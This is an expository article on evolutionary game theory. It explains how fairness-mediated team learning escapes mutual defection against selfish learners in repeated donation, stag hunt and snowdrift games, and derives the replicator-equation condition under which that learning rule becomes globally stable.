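# How replicator dynamics decide whether a cooperative learning rule can displace selfish learners in repeated games

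## The games, the strategies and selfish learning

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population when individuals copy or inherit whatever earns the most. Usually the behaviour is a strategy, a plan for playing some game, but it can also be a learning rule, the procedure by which a player revises its strategy. A selfish learner changes its strategy only when the change raises its own payoff. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found that a rule that also gives weight to the partner's payoff drives selfish learning to extinction in many repeated games. Their rule, fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), balances fairness between the two players against their joint payoff. Its success is surprising because a rule spreads only through the payoff it brings to its user, and a selfish partner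 can take what such a learner offers and return nothing. The explanation depends on the games, the strategies available in them, and how selfish learners do when they meet each other.

### Three games

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation, T, and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff", S. In all three games, players do better under mutual cooperation than mutual defection (R > P), a defector earns more than the cooperator it meets (T > S), and every player prefers a partner who cooperates (R > S and T > P). The games differ in the overall ranking of the four payoffs.

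The prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T > R > P > S. Defection pays more against either choice by the partner, so two self-interested players who meet for one round both defect and get P, though both would prefer R. The donation game is its simplest version. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. This makes R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. With b = 2 and c = 1, the version behind most of the numbers in this section, the row player's payoffs are:

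| Donation game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare each. Its ranking is R > T > P > S. The best choice is to do whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the single round, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. The example here, like the snowdrift example after it, uses payoffs from the simulations of McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), the preprint version of the same study:

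| Stag hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

In the snowdrift game two drivers sit behind a bank of snow. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone still beats staying stuck. The ranking is T > R > S > P, and the best choice is the opposite of the partner's:

| Snowdrift game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
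|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | −1 |

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) describes all three games with two parameters, u and v. It rescales the payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0, and writes S = u and T = 1 + v. Then u is what a player gains by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and v is what it gains by defecting on a cooperator. In the prisoner's dilemma, u is negative and v is positive. Both are negative in the stag hunt and positive in the snowdrift game.

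In a repeated game, players can also take turns cooperating, one in even rounds and the other in odd rounds, so that each averages (S + T)/2 per round. In the three matrices above, taking turns yields 0.5, 2.5 and 2, less than the R of 1, 5 and 3, so mutual cooperation is the efficient outcome, the one with the highest joint payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, however, players who alternate average 4 per round, while players who always cooperate get only 3. Alternating also yields more than mutual cooperation in some snowdrift games, but never in a stag hunt, because R exceeds both S and T there.

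### Repetition and memory-one strategies

After each round, the game continues with probability λ. McAvoy and colleagues set λ to 0.999, so a game lasts 1,000 rounds on average. Players in a long game can base their cooperation on what their partner has done, which is impossible in a single round.

Strategies could use the whole history of play, but the study restricts them to memory-one strategies, which use only the last round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities. The first, p₀, is the chance of cooperating in the opening round. The other four, (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), are the chances of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round, with the player's own move written first. So p_CD applies when the player cooperated and its partner defected. Two famous strategies look like this:

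- **Always-defect:** p₀ = 0 and (0, 0, 0, 0).
- **Tit-for-tat:** p₀ = 1 and (1, 0, 1, 0). The player opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move.

The restriction is a real simplification, though a defensible one: as McAvoy and colleagues note, memory-one strategies approximate human play in economic experiments reasonably well. It also makes the payoffs computable without simulating any rounds. Suppose player X uses strategy p and player Y uses strategy q. Each round ends in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD, and the two strategies fix the odds of moving from any state to any other. From CC, for instance, the next round is CC with probability p_CC × q_CC and CD with probability p_CC × (1 − q_CC). (A round that X records as CD is DC from Y's side, so the relevant probability for Y is then q_DC.) A process of this kind, where the next state depends only on the present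 one, is a Markov chain. Collect the sixteen transition probabilities in a matrix M, and the probabilities of the four states in the opening round in a row vector ν₀. The average payoff per round to X is then

π_X(p, q) = (1 − λ) ν₀ (I − λM)⁻¹ · (R, S, T, P),

where I is the identity matrix and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Everything before the dot is a list of four weights that sum to one: the shares of play that the pair spends in CC, CD, DC and DD, with later rounds counting for less because the game may have stopped by then. The formula for Y is the same with S and T exchanged.

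Tit-for-tat against always-defect in the donation game is simple enough to work out by hand. The opening round is CD and every later round is DD, so the weights are 0.001 on CD and 0.999 on DD. Tit-for-tat earns −0.001 per round and always-defect earns 0.002. Two tit-for-tat players stay in CC throughout and earn 1 each. A player facing tit-for-tat therefore loses almost all of that payoff by always defecting.

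The donation game's payoffs satisfy R + P = S + T. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, point out that under this condition payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates, not when. A player earns b times its partner's cooperation rate minus c times its own.

### Selfish learning as local search

Players start with random strategies and then revise them. Each chance for a player to revise is one learning step. In the study's version of selfish learning, the player draws a candidate strategy close to its present one. Any probability being changed moves by a random amount of at most 0.1 in either direction, stopping at 0 or 1 if it would overshoot. The player then compares how much the candidate and its present strategy earn against the partner's current strategy, and adopts the candidate only if it earns more.

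A selfish learner only has to judge correctly whether a small change to its strategy would leave it better off. It doesn't need to know its partner's strategy or compute a best reply. The rule is short-sighted because it treats the partner's strategy as fixed, even though the partner is learning too.

Whether a selfish learner adopts a candidate strategy depends on the opponent's strategy. For example, a player who always defects in the donation game might try a candidate that raises p_DD, the probability of cooperating after mutual defection, from 0 to 0.1. Against tit-for-tat, the player loses 1 in each round it cooperates and gains 2 in the next. This cycle takes about twelve rounds, so the candidate earns roughly 0.08 per round, compared with 0.002 for always defecting, and the player adopts it. Against always-defect, the player loses 1 each time it cooperates and gains nothing afterward.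 The candidate then earns about −0.09 per round, compared with 0 for the present strategy, so the player rejects it.

### Why two defectors stay where they are

The second half of that example holds for any candidate strategy when both players use always-defect. If one player tries a candidate that cooperates in a share x of play, the partner still never cooperates, so the candidate's payoff is −cx, which is a loss when x is above zero and a tie when x is zero. Raising p₀ or p_DD makes x positive, while raising only p_CC, p_CD or p_DC leaves it at zero, because the pair never reaches the situations in which those probabilities apply. A selfish learner rejects a candidate that loses or ties, so neither player ever changes strategy. Larger steps would not help, and neither would a larger benefit b, which does not appear in the payoff. Accordingly, McAvoy and colleagues found no escape from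 always-defect at any benefit-to-cost ratio in their simulations.

The argument holds in any game where P exceeds S, which includes the stag hunt and every other prisoner's dilemma. It fails in the snowdrift game, where a player facing a defector gains by cooperating. It also requires players to reject changes that leave their payoff the same. If they accepted such changes, p_CC and p_DC could drift upward until one player was ready to reciprocate cooperation, and its partner would then profit from cooperating.

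Selfish learners are pulled towards always-defect from a much wider range of starting points than exact always-defect. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out this range for reactive strategies, a subset of the memory-one strategies in which a player responds only to its partner's last move. A partner's reciprocity, r, is its probability of cooperating after a cooperation minus its probability of cooperating after a defection. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, while always-defect and always-cooperate both have r = 0. If a player raises its own rate of cooperation by one unit, it loses c, but its partner's rate rises by r units, which returns br. Cooperating more therefore raises the player's payoff only when r exceeds c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is one half. If both of a partner's response probabilities are uniformly random,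 r exceeds one half only one time in eight. In the other seven cases, a selfish learner does best to cooperate less, and this is as true against a partner who is generous without being reciprocal as against a hostile one.

### How often selfish pairs reach cooperation

Cooperative equilibria exist among memory-one strategies, but they are difficult to reach from random starts. Earlier work that McAvoy and colleagues cite identifies four kinds of symmetric equilibrium in the repeated game: both players cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they use "equalizers", strategies that hold the partner's payoff constant whatever the partner does. Two tit-for-tat players are already at an equilibrium of the first kind.

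The study ran 100,000 pairs of selfish learners in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each player began with five random probabilities, drawn from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1 to cover the corners of the strategy space. A run ended once neither player had accepted a change for 10,000 update steps. About 6% of the pairs finished in mutual cooperation. An even smaller number settled into alternation, and payoffs in the rest clustered around mutual defection. McAvoy and colleagues report that about 94% of runs ended in defection. The typical selfish player thus gets close to 0 per round, whereas mutual cooperation would give each player 1.

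The 6% figure is specific to this game. Selfish pairs cooperate more often as the benefit grows relative to the cost, though the ratio must be substantial before cooperation becomes likely. The general pattern seems more robust than the exact figure, since uniformly random starting strategies gave similar qualitative results and a different method of selfish learning fails in much the same way. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) studies players who follow the payoff gradient, changing all their probabilities at once in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, a population of 1,000 such learners in fixed pairs ended with a mean payoff only slightly above 1, although a few pairs reached 3.

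### Two timescales

So far the learning rule has stayed fixed while strategies changed. Competition between rules adds a slower process. In the short run, the model matches players at random into lasting pairs, and each player revises its strategy by its own rule for some number of learning steps. Its payoff after those steps counts as the payoff of its rule against the partner's rule. In the long run, rules spread or die out according to these payoffs, either because players imitate successful learners or because successful learners leave more offspring.

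The separation matters because a learner's aim can differ from the payoff that determines its rule's success. Within a pair, a learner whose rule has another aim, such as fairness, may accept a strategy that lowers its own payoff. In the population, selection rewards only payoff. Selfish learners pursue payoff at every step, but pairs of them mostly earn close to nothing in the donation game. A competing rule has to beat that low return when it first appears in a population of selfish learners.

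## A learning rule that balances fairness and joint payoff

Fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL) differs from selfish learning only in how a player judges a candidate strategy. Both kinds of learner start from random strategies and draw candidates in the same way. A selfish learner considers only its own payoff, whereas an FMTL learner considers both players' payoffs, and tries to raise their sum when they are close and narrow the gap when they are far apart.

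An FMTL learner's own payoff is not a separate aim and counts towards the sum with the same weight as its partner's, so the learner will accept many changes that leave it worse off. *Evolutionary (in)stability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2021), the preprint of the main study, traces both aims to experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one participant proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject offers that would put them well behind, although accepting would pay them more. In the dictator game, one participant alone decides the split. When tokens are worth more to one player, a substantial number of dictators give that player more of them, even if that player is not the dictator. Economic models of fairness usually subtract a penalty for inequality from the player's own payoff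 and have the player maximize the result. An FMTL learner keeps its two aims separate and pursues one of them at each learning step.

### One learning step

Suppose player X uses FMTL and has strategy p, while its partner Y has strategy q. When X gets a chance to revise, it does the following:

1. X finds the gap between the two current payoffs, g = |π_X(p, q) − π_Y(p, q)|.
2. X turns the gap into a probability, ω = exp(−g²/2σ²).
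3. X draws a candidate strategy p′ close to p.
4. With probability ω, X judges the candidate by joint payoff and adopts it if π_X(p′, q) + π_Y(p′, q) is larger than π_X(p, q) + π_Y(p, q).
5. Otherwise X judges the candidate by fairness and adopts it if |π_X(p′, q) − π_Y(p′, q)| is smaller than g.
6. If the candidate fails, X keeps p.

X applies only one of the two tests at each step, so a candidate can pass the joint-payoff test while widening the gap between the payoffs, or pass the fairness test while lowering both. As with selfish learning, a tie counts as a failure. In the simulations, an improvement had to exceed 10⁻¹² so that rounding errors did not count as improvements.

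The parameter σ sets how much inequality the player tolerates. As σ shrinks towards zero, the player judges every candidate by fairness unless the payoffs are exactly equal. As σ grows without limit, the player judges every candidate by joint payoff. McAvoy and colleagues used σ = 0.1 for the donation game, chosen from trial runs. The bell-shaped formula for ω seems not to matter much, because they also tried a curve that falls to exactly zero beyond a chosen gap and saw no significant qualitative difference as long as its parameters suited the game.

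In the donation game both tests come down to rates of cooperation. Let x be the share of rounds in which X cooperates and y the share in which Y does. X earns by − cx and Y earns bx − cy, so

joint payoff = (b − c)(x + y), and gap = (b + c)|x − y|.

Since b exceeds c, a candidate passes the joint-payoff test if it increases the total amount of cooperation. It passes the fairness test if it brings the two rates of cooperation closer together. With b = 2 and c = 1, the gap is three times the difference between the rates, and σ = 0.1 gives these probabilities:

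| Payoff gap | Difference in cooperation rates | ω, the chance of judging by joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 percentage points | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 percentage points | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 percentage points | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 10 percentage points | 0.01 |

This tolerance is narrow. If one player cooperates in 50% of rounds and the other in 40%, an FMTL learner in either position will judge 99 of every 100 candidates by fairness. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, the payoff gap is 3 and ω is exp(−450), which is effectively zero.

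### The escape from mutual defection

McAvoy and colleagues tested FMTL from the worst starting point, with both players using always-defect. Two selfish learners never leave this state, but when one of the two used FMTL, the pair almost always ended up cooperating. The preprint illustrates the order of events with a short run in an infinitely repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where the opening move does not matter. The numbers below come from the payoff formula for that game, not from the run.

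Both players earn 0 at the start, so the payoff gap is zero, ω is 1, and the FMTL learner judges its candidate by joint payoff. Suppose the candidate raises p_DD, the chance of cooperating after mutual defection, from 0 to 0.1. Against a partner who never cooperates, the learner would then cooperate in one round out of eleven, earning −0.09 while the partner earns 0.18. Their joint payoff would rise from 0 to 0.09, so the learner adopts the candidate. A selfish learner would reject it because its own payoff would fall from 0 to −0.09.

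Now the gap is 0.27 and ω has dropped to 0.02. The FMTL learner judges nearly every candidate by fairness, and it can only narrow the gap with a constant defector by cooperating less. If it next adopts a candidate with p_DD = 0.02, it cooperates in one round out of 51, the gap falls to 0.06, and ω rises back to 0.84. The learner is again more likely to judge candidates by joint payoff, and it will soon try more cooperation. It keeps alternating between cooperating a little more and a little less. The two tests are equally likely when the gap is about 0.12. At that gap, the learner loses about 0.04 per round against a constant defector.

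The learner can make progress despite this wavering because a candidate can change several probabilities at once, not just p_DD. Two of them, p_CC and p_DC, have no effect on either payoff as long as the partner always defects, so neither test constrains them. They start at zero, so they can only rise at first, and afterwards they drift up or down as the learner adopts candidates for other reasons. Meanwhile, the fairness test keeps lowering p_CD and p_DD, the chances of cooperating after the partner has defected. The learner can therefore arrive at a strategy that cooperates much more often after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects, even though reciprocity is not one of its aims.

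The selfish partner has no reason to change until this reciprocity is strong enough. McAvoy and colleagues list the known conditions under which mutual defection is an equilibrium among memory-one strategies. In the donation game, when the FMTL learner's p_DD is zero, mutual defection stops being the partner's best reply as soon as

b × p_DC > c × (1 − p_CD).

A single act of cooperation costs the partner c. With probability p_DC, the FMTL learner answers with cooperation in the next round, which brings the partner b, and a positive p_CD means that the learner may carry on for some rounds after that. If p_CD is zero, the condition is that p_DC exceeds c/b, which is one half when b = 2 and c = 1. With steps of at most 0.1, an FMTL learner that begins at always-defect needs at least four accepted changes to get past the condition, even if every one of them goes in the right direction. (The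 illustrated run uses steps of up to 0.2 to keep it short.)

Suppose the FMTL learner now returns cooperation with probability 0.7 and never cooperates after a defection. A partner that tries cooperating in one round out of ten gives up 0.1 per round and gets back 0.14. Its payoff rises from 0 to 0.04, so even a selfish learner adopts the change. The FMTL learner earns 0.2 − 0.07 = 0.13, which is 0.09 more than its partner. Returning cooperation more often would now both raise the joint payoff and narrow this gap, so the FMTL learner will adopt such a change whichever test it applies. That makes cooperation more profitable for the partner, which then cooperates more too. The rates of cooperation climb until both players cooperate in every round and earn 1 each. No candidate can then raise the joint payoff or narrow the gap, which is already zero.

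Until its partner begins to cooperate, the FMTL learner earns less than the 0 it could have had by defecting throughout, while the partner earns more than 0. The narrow tolerance keeps the learner's loss small. With the numbers above, it loses a few hundredths per round for most of the wait, against an eventual gain of 1. A player whose success depended on the first few learning steps would still do better with the selfish rule.

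McAvoy and colleagues prove that a pair in the donation game cannot settle at mutual defection if at least one player uses FMTL. The payoff gap is zero there, so the FMTL learner judges changes by joint payoff, and any increase in p_DD adds b − c for every extra act of cooperation. This argument fails in some other games, where one player cannot raise the joint payoff alone. They also prove that while all of a learner's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, some small change will narrow any existing gap, and some small change will raise the joint payoff. An FMTL learner can therefore run out of improvements only when at least one of its probabilities has reached 0 or 1. Neither result guarantees that the pair will go on to full cooperation, and the evidence for that comes from simulations.

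### Results in the donation game

From random starting strategies, McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 pairs of one FMTL learner and one selfish learner, with b = 2 and c = 1 and the same stopping rule as for selfish pairs:

| Pair | Runs with a nearly efficient outcome | Runs with nearly equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish learners | 6% | over 99% |
| FMTL and selfish | over 99% | over 99% |

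Replacing one selfish learner in a pair with an FMTL learner is enough to turn near-certain defection into near-certain cooperation. Two FMTL learners also mostly end up cooperating, which is less surprising. The right-hand column shows that selfish pairs end up equal too, because two defectors earn the same. So in this game FMTL increases how much the players earn, not how evenly they share it.

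An FMTL learner and a selfish partner reach almost full cooperation even when the benefit b is not much larger than the cost c, where two selfish learners rarely cooperate. In the simulations, these mixed pairs reliably escaped from always-defect across the range of ratios. The escape depends on two conditions. For the FMTL learner to offer some cooperation, b only has to exceed c. For the selfish partner to respond, b × p_DC has to exceed c × (1 − p_CD), which is harder to meet when the benefit is smaller. If b is 1.25 times c and p_CD is zero, the FMTL learner must return cooperation more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% when b is twice c. But p_DC can still drift that high because nothing constrains it while the partner defects.

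The strategies at the end of these runs vary a great deal. The simplest thing most of them have in common is that both players always cooperate after mutual cooperation, that is, p_CC = 1 on both sides. One might have expected the process to converge on tit-for-tat or some other well-known strategy, but cooperation does not require it. With b = 2 and c = 1, full cooperation is a best reply to a strategy that meets three conditions:

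- p_CC = 1,
- p_DC ≤ 2(1 − p_CD),
- p_DD ≤ 1 − p_CD.

Tit-for-tat meets these conditions, as do (1, 0, 0, 0), which never forgives a defection, and (1, 0.3, 1, 0.3), which forgives three defections in ten. Always-cooperate, (1, 1, 1, 1), does not, because a partner could defect against it without penalty. Once both players cooperate in every round, changes to p_CD, p_DC and p_DD no longer affect any payoff, so the learners reject them and those probabilities stay where they are.

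If an FMTL learner reaches full cooperation with an overly forgiving strategy, the cooperation does not last long. A selfish partner learns to gain by defecting now and then, which opens a gap between their payoffs, and the learner goes back to judging by fairness. It then adopts changes that make it cooperate less after a defection, until the partner no longer gains by defecting. McAvoy and colleagues made a video of one full escape from always-defect. It plots the payoffs that any partner could reach against the FMTL learner's current strategy. By the end, any move away from the mutual-cooperation payoffs would lower the partner's own score.

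### Removing one part at a time

In the preprint, McAvoy and colleagues tested whether a simpler rule might do just as well by pairing three altered rules with a selfish learner in the same donation game, again from 100,000 random starts each. The first two are the extremes of FMTL, where σ approaches zero or infinity. The third keeps the fairness test but replaces joint payoff with the player's own payoff.

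| Rule | Test when payoffs are close | Test when payoffs are far apart | Usual result against a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTL | Joint payoff | Gap | Both cooperate |
| Fairness alone | Gap | Gap | Equal payoffs, often low |
| Joint payoff alone | Joint payoff | Joint payoff | The partner exploits the learner |
| Fairness with selfishness | Own payoff | Gap | Substantial defection, much as with two selfish learners |

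A player who values only fairness has no reason to change its strategy once both players earn the same, however little that is. If both start by always defecting, the payoff gap is already zero, so the fairness learner never changes its strategy, and neither does its selfish partner. From other starting points, the partner determines how much both earn. Suppose each player cooperates in half the rounds regardless of what the other does, and each earns 0.5. If the partner cuts its cooperation rate to 40%, it earns 0.6 and the fairness learner earns 0.3. The learner closes the gap by cutting its own rate to 40%, and both earn 0.4. The partner cuts again, the learner follows, and their payoffs stay roughly equal as both fall towards zero. The learner would follow just as readily if the partner cooperated more, which probably explains why only some of these runs end badly. But the learner never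 raises its cooperation rate first, and a selfish partner raises its own only if the learner happens to reciprocate enough.

Maximising joint payoff alone fails for the opposite reason. In this game each extra act of cooperation adds b − c to the sum whether or not the partner returns it, so a learner facing a defector keeps raising its chances of cooperating after being defected on, and tends to end up cooperating unconditionally. The partner then does best to defect in every round, because its behaviour no longer affects whether the learner cooperates. The learner gets −1 and the partner gets 2, for a joint payoff of 1, half of what mutual cooperation would bring. An FMTL learner would have started withdrawing cooperation when the gap between the two payoffs was around a tenth, long before it reached 3.

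The third rule protects the player from exploitation and otherwise lets it pursue its own interest, but it leaves the player stuck at mutual defection, just as two selfish learners would be. The payoff gap there is zero, so the player judges candidates by its own payoff and rejects the first bit of cooperation because it would lower that payoff by 0.09. The fairness test applies only when payoffs differ, and a player who has fallen behind a defector can narrow the gap only by cooperating less, which a selfish learner would do anyway.

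## The replicator equation and the condition for global stability

An FMTL learner often accepts changes that lower its own payoff. Whether its rule can still spread depends on each rule's average payoffs against both kinds of partner. McAvoy and colleagues treat the contest as a "supergame" built on the repeated game, in which a player's strategy is its learning rule.

### From simulated pairs to a matrix

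A pair can consist of two FMTL learners, two selfish learners, or one of each. For each combination, the simulation averages the payoffs that many pairs have reached after n learning steps, where n is the learning horizon. The mixed pairs supply two averages, one for each rule, which makes four numbers in all:

| Payoff to | Partner uses FMTL | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| FMTL | a_FF | a_FS |
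| Selfish learner | a_SF | a_SS |

For the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the published outcome frequencies give a rough idea of these numbers at a long horizon. Mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0, so the 6% of selfish pairs that cooperate put a_SS at about 0.06. The 99% of mixed pairs that cooperate put a_FS and a_SF at about 0.99, and the same figure will do for pairs of FMTL learners:

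| Payoff to | Partner uses FMTL | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| FMTL | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Selfish learner | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Comparing the entries within a column shows which rule earns the higher payoff against a given partner rule. The first column gives A = a_FF − a_SF, which is about 0 here, and the second gives B = a_FS − a_SS, which is about 0.93. FMTL's whole advantage therefore comes from pairs in which the partner is selfish.

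### Deriving the equation

Let x be the share of FMTL learners in the population, so that 1 − x is the share of selfish learners. If the model pairs players at random, anyone's partner uses FMTL with probability x. The mean payoffs of the two rules are therefore

f_F = x·a_FF + (1 − x)·a_FS,

f_S = x·a_SF + (1 − x)·a_SS.

The step from payoffs to growth comes from Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, who wanted a general account of how a population moves when it is away from equilibrium. They assumed that the number of individuals of each type grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the type's current payoff. If there are n_F FMTL learners in a population of N, then n_F grows at the rate f_F, and N grows at the average rate f̄ = x·f_F + (1 − x)·f_S. The share x = n_F/N grows at the difference between the two rates:

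dx/dt = x(f_F − f̄).

Schuster and Sigmund named the replicator equation in 1983, according to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026).

With two types it simplifies further. Substituting for f̄ gives f_F − f̄ = (1 − x)(f_F − f_S), and subtracting the two mean payoffs gives f_F − f_S = xA + (1 − x)B. Hence

**dx/dt = x(1 − x)[xA + (1 − x)B].**

The bracket is FMTL's payoff advantage over selfish learning in the current population. It averages A and B, weighted by how often a player meets each kind of partner. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when one rule is absent, so a rule that has died out never comes back. The four payoffs affect the dynamics only through A and B, so adding 10 to everything a player earns against FMTL partners, whichever rule the player uses, would change nothing. Neither difference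 compares a_SF with a_FS, the payoffs of the two players in a mixed pair.

The equation also applies when learning rules spread by imitation rather than reproduction. Suppose each player occasionally meets another at random, compares payoffs, and copies the other's learning rule with a probability proportional to how much more that rule earns on average. A selfish learner meets an FMTL learner with probability x, so when FMTL earns more, selfish learners switch to it at the total rate (1 − x)·x·(f_F − f_S), the same expression as before. When selfish learning earns more, FMTL learners switch to it instead. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, list two more copying procedures that lead to the replicator equation. Players are more likely to copy a rule the more it earns in one procedure, and more likely to abandon their own rule the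 less it earns in the other.

The equation makes some strong assumptions. It treats the population as infinite, so chance plays no part, whereas in a population of 100 a lone FMTL learner could fail to find imitators however well its rule does. It pairs players at random, so FMTL learners can't cluster together. Selection acts only on mean payoffs, so a rule that gives six users in a hundred a payoff of 1 and the rest 0 grows exactly as fast as a rule that gives everyone 0.06. How evenly two users of the same rule split a given total also makes no difference, so fairness can help FMTL spread only by raising its users' average payoff. Finally, the matrix stays fixed while the shares change, so one learning horizon n has to be chosen in advance. A different n can change A and B, and even their signs.

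### What the signs of A and B decide

As x goes from 0 to 1, the bracket xA + (1 − x)B follows a straight line from B to A. A straight line that is not zero everywhere crosses zero at most once, so very few outcomes are possible:

| A | B | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero, but not both zero | FMTL takes over |
| Negative or zero | Negative or zero, but not both zero | Selfish learning takes over |
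| Negative | Positive | The rules coexist, with FMTL at the share x* = B/(B + \|A\|) |
| Positive | Negative | Bistable: FMTL takes over from above x* = \|B\|/(A + \|B\|) and dies out from below it |
| Zero | Zero | The shares never change |

Both formulas for x* come from setting the bracket to zero, but the population moves in opposite directions around x* in the two cases. If A is negative and B positive, FMTL earns more while it is rare and less once it is common, so the population returns to x* after a disturbance. If A is positive and B negative, FMTL earns more only when it is common, so any disturbance moves the population further from x*. With A = 0.3 and B = −0.1, for example, x* is 0.1/0.4, so FMTL would need more than 25% of the population before it could spread.

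*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) gives the same classification for any two types. It calls a type "risk dominant" in the bistable case if that type wins from more than half of the possible starting shares. FMTL is risk dominant when A is larger than |B|, which puts the threshold below one half.

The three games from the start illustrate the classification if each is a single round between players who always cooperate and players who always defect. A is then R − T, and B is S − P. In the donation game both are −1, so defectors take over. In the stag hunt matrix A is 1 and B is −1, so cooperators need more than half the population to spread. In the snowdrift matrix A is −1 and B is 1, and the population settles at an even mix. The contest between learning rules has its own matrix, which need not be of the same kind as the game the learners play. In the donation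 game, for example, cooperation loses to defection in the single round, but in the contest between learning rules at a long horizon, A is about 0 and B is clearly positive.

The table covers only two rules. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* notes that there are 49 possible kinds of dynamics with three types. There appears to be no complete list for more than three. A result for FMTL against selfish learning therefore does not necessarily hold in a population that contains a third rule.

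### Proof of the condition for global stability

FMTL is globally stable if it takes over from every starting population that contains it, however small its share. The claim is that this happens exactly when neither A nor B is negative and at least one is positive.

Suppose first that the condition holds. In any mixed population, x and 1 − x are both positive, so whichever of A and B is positive has a positive weight, and the other cannot cancel it. The bracket is therefore positive and x rises. Since x cannot exceed 1, it must approach a limit. If that limit were below 1, the rate of increase would be positive there and would stay above some fixed positive number at all nearby shares. Then x would pass the limit in a finite time, which is a contradiction, so the limit is 1.

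Now suppose the condition fails. If A and B are both zero, the shares never change. If B is negative, the bracket is negative when x is close to zero, so FMTL's share shrinks whenever it starts out small enough. If A is negative, the bracket is negative when x is close to 1, so FMTL's share shrinks whenever it comes near to taking over, and it can never take over completely. In each case FMTL fails to take over from some mixed starting population, which proves the claim.

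The condition allows one of the two differences to be zero because every mixed population contains partners of both kinds. In the donation game, an FMTL learner earns the same as a selfish learner when the partner uses FMTL, but 0.93 more when the partner is selfish.

### Invasion and evolutionary stability

Global stability is a stronger property than the ability to invade. A rule can invade if its share of the population grows from close to zero. At that share, an FMTL learner almost always has a selfish partner, so invasion depends mainly on B. FMTL can invade if B is positive, or if B is zero and A is positive. But it may not take over the population. If B is positive and A is negative, FMTL spreads only until its share reaches x*, and some selfish learners remain.

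An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) resists invasion by other strategies. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the idea in 1973. Taylor and Jonker apply it to whole populations, calling a state evolutionarily stable if any sufficiently small group that deviates from it earns less, on average, than the rest. If a small share ε of an all-FMTL population switches to selfish learning, FMTL's advantage is (1 − ε)A + εB. This is positive for every sufficiently small ε if A is positive, or if A is zero and B is positive. FMTL can meet this condition and still be unable to invade, as in the bistable case, where it resists invasion once it is common but dies out if its initial share is too low.

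For two rules, FMTL is globally stable exactly when it can invade and is evolutionarily stable. The donation game meets the first condition and narrowly meets the second. With A at zero, a few selfish learners in an FMTL population would earn as much as everyone else if they never met one another, and they earn less only because they occasionally do. Taylor and Jonker call an ESS "regular" if any absent type would earn strictly less than the types already there. They prove that a population disturbed slightly from a regular ESS returns to it, and they argue that almost every ESS is regular because an exact tie between payoffs is a coincidence. In the donation game, the near-tie arises because both rules reach full cooperation with an FMTL partner, and no pair can earn more than that in total.

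### How fast FMTL takes over

With A = 0, the equation for the donation game becomes dx/dt = Bx(1 − x)². Separating the variables and integrating gives the time needed to go from a share x₀ to a share x:

t = (1/B)[ln(x/(1 − x)) + 1/(1 − x) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) − 1/(1 − x₀)].

One unit of time is however long a type would take to multiply its share by about 2.7 if it steadily earned 1 more than the population average. How long that is in generations or years depends on how quickly players reproduce or copy one another, which the model leaves open. With B = 0.93 and one FMTL learner per thousand players at the start, the formula gives:

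| Share of FMTL | Time units since the start | FMTL's payoff advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 19.5 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 119 | 0.009 |
| 99.9% | 1,089 | 0.0009 |

FMTL reaches half the population after about 8.5 time units and then needs about 110 more to reach 99%. Its advantage shrinks because selfish learners do badly only with each other, and they rarely meet once their share is small. When FMTL has a 99% share, a selfish learner has a selfish partner one time in a hundred. Otherwise its FMTL partner leads it to cooperate, and it earns as much as anyone. If A were also 0.93, FMTL would reach half the population after 7.4 time units and 99% after 12.4.

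The slow finish makes little difference to the population's mean payoff. When FMTL has a 90% share, only one pair in a hundred consists of two selfish learners, and the mean payoff is already about 0.98, compared with 0.99 at the end. McAvoy and colleagues plot the spread of FMTL from the same starting share of 0.001, for benefits b from 2 to 15 with c = 1, and describe it as quick. That is fair for the rise to a large majority, but at b = 2 selfish learning takes far longer to die out.

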